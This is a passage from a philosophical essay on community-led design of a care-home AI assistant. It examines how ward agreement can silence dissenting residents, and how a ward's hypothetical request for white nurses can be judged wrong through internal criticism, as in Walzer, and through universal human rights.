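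The objection about power applies at least as strongly to aggregation. Visitors to the Moral Machine didn't choose the nine factors or how the results would be used. Many participatory projects resemble surveys in this respect, since 68 of the 80 elicited preferences or values, and 57 of those 68 did so only once. A private form does, however, protect people from pressure by the headmaster.

### The minority in the room

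Suppose 18 of the 20 residents on a ward want the assistant to remind people about their medicine aloud at lunch. They find it friendly, and fewer of them forget to take it. The other two take tablets for HIV and don't want anyone to know. To object, they would have to explain why to the people they eat with, so they keep quiet, and the minutes record that everyone agreed.

The merged voting models showed that a national average can also override a minority, but local agreement can be harder on dissenters. A care home resident who disagrees with the majority still has to see them every day, unlike someone who fills in a form at home. Moving out of a care home is also much harder than giving up a chatbot.

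Participatory designers disagree about how much agreement to seek. Sloane and colleagues distinguish a tradition that aims at consensus from one that values friction and dissent. *Participatory AI* says that workplaces and other settings are full of conflicts that design can't solve but designers still have to handle. A designer who believes this shouldn't take a unanimous meeting as a sign of success. She could hold a secret ballot after the discussion. If everybody agreed aloud but only 18 agreed on paper, she would know that some people had kept their objections to themselves, and counting separate answers would have corrected a fault in the workshop.

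Finding the objection doesn't settle it, since the two residents would still lose the ballot. The better reply to the objection about dissent is to leave some choices to individuals. If each resident can choose between a spoken reminder and a silent one on a wristband, the two can have their privacy without depriving the other 18 of anything. Discussion has an advantage over a survey here, provided that residents can take part safely. One of the two could tell a nurse in confidence, and the nurse could suggest wristbands without saying who had asked. A survey would probably show only that 10 per cent of residents disliked the idea.

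This doesn't work for a microphone in the day room, which has to be either on or off. Some people won't get their way, and a fair process can only make sure that they have been heard and can raise the matter again.

### When everyone agrees and is wrong

Suppose the residents of another ward hold six careful meetings. Everybody gets a turn to speak, and they all agree in a secret ballot that the assistant should let a resident ask for a white nurse. The nurses from Ghana and the Philippines also attend, and they say they are used to it and would rather not argue.

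A supporter of collaborative development can still call this wrong, because the method doesn't require defining "right" as whatever a community works out together. Under that definition, a community could never make a mistake. Residents can have the authority to decide how their assistant works and still decide badly, just as a patient may refuse an operation that would save his life. The surgeon can respect his refusal while thinking it a terrible mistake.

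The residents probably aren't entitled to make this decision. Their claim to authority came from living with the assistant and from its handling of facts about their bodies, and it doesn't extend to how the home treats its staff. But even if they had that authority, the decision would be wrong, and a critic would need a standard for judging it wrong.

Surveys also need such a standard, because counting answers can't correct a prejudice that most respondents share. A national poll might reduce the effect of a local prejudice, but it could also impose a common national prejudice on wards that didn't share it.

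Some advocates of community-led ethics already accept that communities can be morally wrong. Henriques, Nicolau and Montague (2023), in *Frameworking for a Community-led Feminist Ethics*, are developing a toolkit that communities can use without researchers. They hold that moral agendas are contingent, and conclude that people need to examine them, because unexamined agendas can support oppressive values. A relativist might instead treat contingency as a reason to leave a community alone.

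The designers' standard for calling something oppressive comes from feminist theory and from work on justice by Nancy Fraser and Amartya Sen. A ward that has agreed to ask for white nurses may not accept any of these ideas. The standard could still be right, but by using it the designers bring their own moral commitments to the community, and they should say so.

### The critic from within

In *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987), the philosopher Michael Walzer argues that critics can often judge a community by interpreting values it already has. His main example is the prophet Amos, who condemned wealthy Israelites for cheating and oppressing the poor. Amos didn't need a new moral theory, because he could remind them of their own laws and of their ancestors' escape from slavery in Egypt. Walzer contrasts Amos with Jonah, who went to the foreign city of Nineveh and announced that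 it would soon be destroyed.

On the ward, a critic like Amos might be a resident who remembers how the whole ward complained last winter when a doctor was short with a woman because of her Glasgow accent. They said everyone there deserved courtesy, and the critic could ask why that doesn't apply to a nurse from Accra. Her neighbours already accept that reason, so it is more likely to move them than a lecture from the supplier. Collaborative development suits this kind of criticism well because it brings people together to argue about what their values require. A survey could record both the complaint about the doctor and the preference for white nurses without anyone having to reconcile them.

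Walzer's method depends on the values a community already holds. If the residents had always reserved courtesy for people like themselves, the critic could accuse them of cruelty but not of inconsistency. A bigoted resident can also interpret the ward's traditions, perhaps accurately. Walzer had argued earlier, in *Spheres of Justice* (1983), that a society is just if it lives by its members' shared understandings. Ronald Dworkin objected that, by this standard, a caste system would be just in any society whose members accepted it.

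Walzer also recognised a minimal code that applies everywhere, with rules against wrongs such as murder, deceit and gross cruelty. Under it, Amos could condemn neighbouring peoples for atrocities in war even though they didn't share Israel's laws. But choosing nurses by skin colour isn't murder, and most people wouldn't call it gross cruelty, so the minimal code may not cover much ordinary discrimination.

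### Local values and universal rights

Mager, Eitenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Situated ethics*, propose a more demanding universal standard. They argue that principles such as privacy and transparency mean different things to people in different places, and that co-design and community-driven work could help avoid imposing these principles from above. But they would keep a commitment to universal human rights, to fight abuses of power and "discrimination in the name of cultural values". Under this standard, the residents could decide what privacy means on their ward but couldn't vote to discriminate against the nurses.

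Research behind the article gives some reason to think that communities could accept such a limit. Mager and colleagues draw on AGIDE, a project by the Austrian Academy of Sciences and ten other academies around the world. The Austrian Academy of Sciences (2024) reported a "remarkable consistency in core values", although the researchers had expected different values to explain different attitudes to digital technology. This makes universal rights seem less foreign to most places, but people can share a value and still apply it only to their own group.

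The harder problem is that rights need interpretation as much as privacy does. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that everyone has its rights without distinction of race, colour or sex. Suppose a woman on the ward asks for a female nurse to wash her. She is choosing by sex, as the other residents chose by colour. Most people would still grant her request and refuse theirs. They might say that she is protecting her modesty and doesn't think less of male nurses, while the residents who asked for a white nurse are treating other nurses as inferior. That is a good argument, but it relies on much more than the words of the Declaration.

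So somebody has to say what the right requires here. If the residents do, they can interpret it to suit the rule they have already agreed on. An outsider would be deciding part of the ward's ethics, which the community-led approach was supposed to prevent.

The combination can still be stable if the outsider has a limited job. Human rights courts work somewhat like this. In 1981, the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of Jeffrey Dudgeon, a gay man from Belfast, where sex between men was still a crime. The court accepted that the moral climate in Northern Ireland was relevant and that many people there opposed changing the law, but it ruled that the law violated his right to respect for his private life. It didn't tell people in Northern Ireland what to think about homosexuality, and it left the age of consent for national authorities to set.

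The same history shows that outsiders can be wrong too. In the 1950s, the European Commission of Human Rights rejected complaints from gay men about a similar law in West Germany, under the same convention. The interpretation of the convention changed partly because people kept bringing cases and arguing. Universal rights therefore still require moral argument, but they allow a person who has lost the argument at home to continue it elsewhere, before people who have to give reasons for their answer.

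Some communities may see even this as a new form of colonialism. The worry is serious, since outsiders have often used universal principles as an excuse to take control. But the British administrators whom Birhane and colleagues describe ruled through local custom. Deferring to whoever speaks for a community, such as a chief or a headmaster, therefore doesn't guarantee its members any freedom, and may only give that person more power.

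The limit would not affect most questions about the assistant. No human right determines whether it should stay silent during lunch or how many times it should repeat a reminder, so the residents can decide those things themselves. For other questions, the home could name someone from outside to whom any resident, relative or staff member may appeal, and who must answer in writing. The nurses who said they would rather not argue would also need to know they could appeal without losing their jobs.
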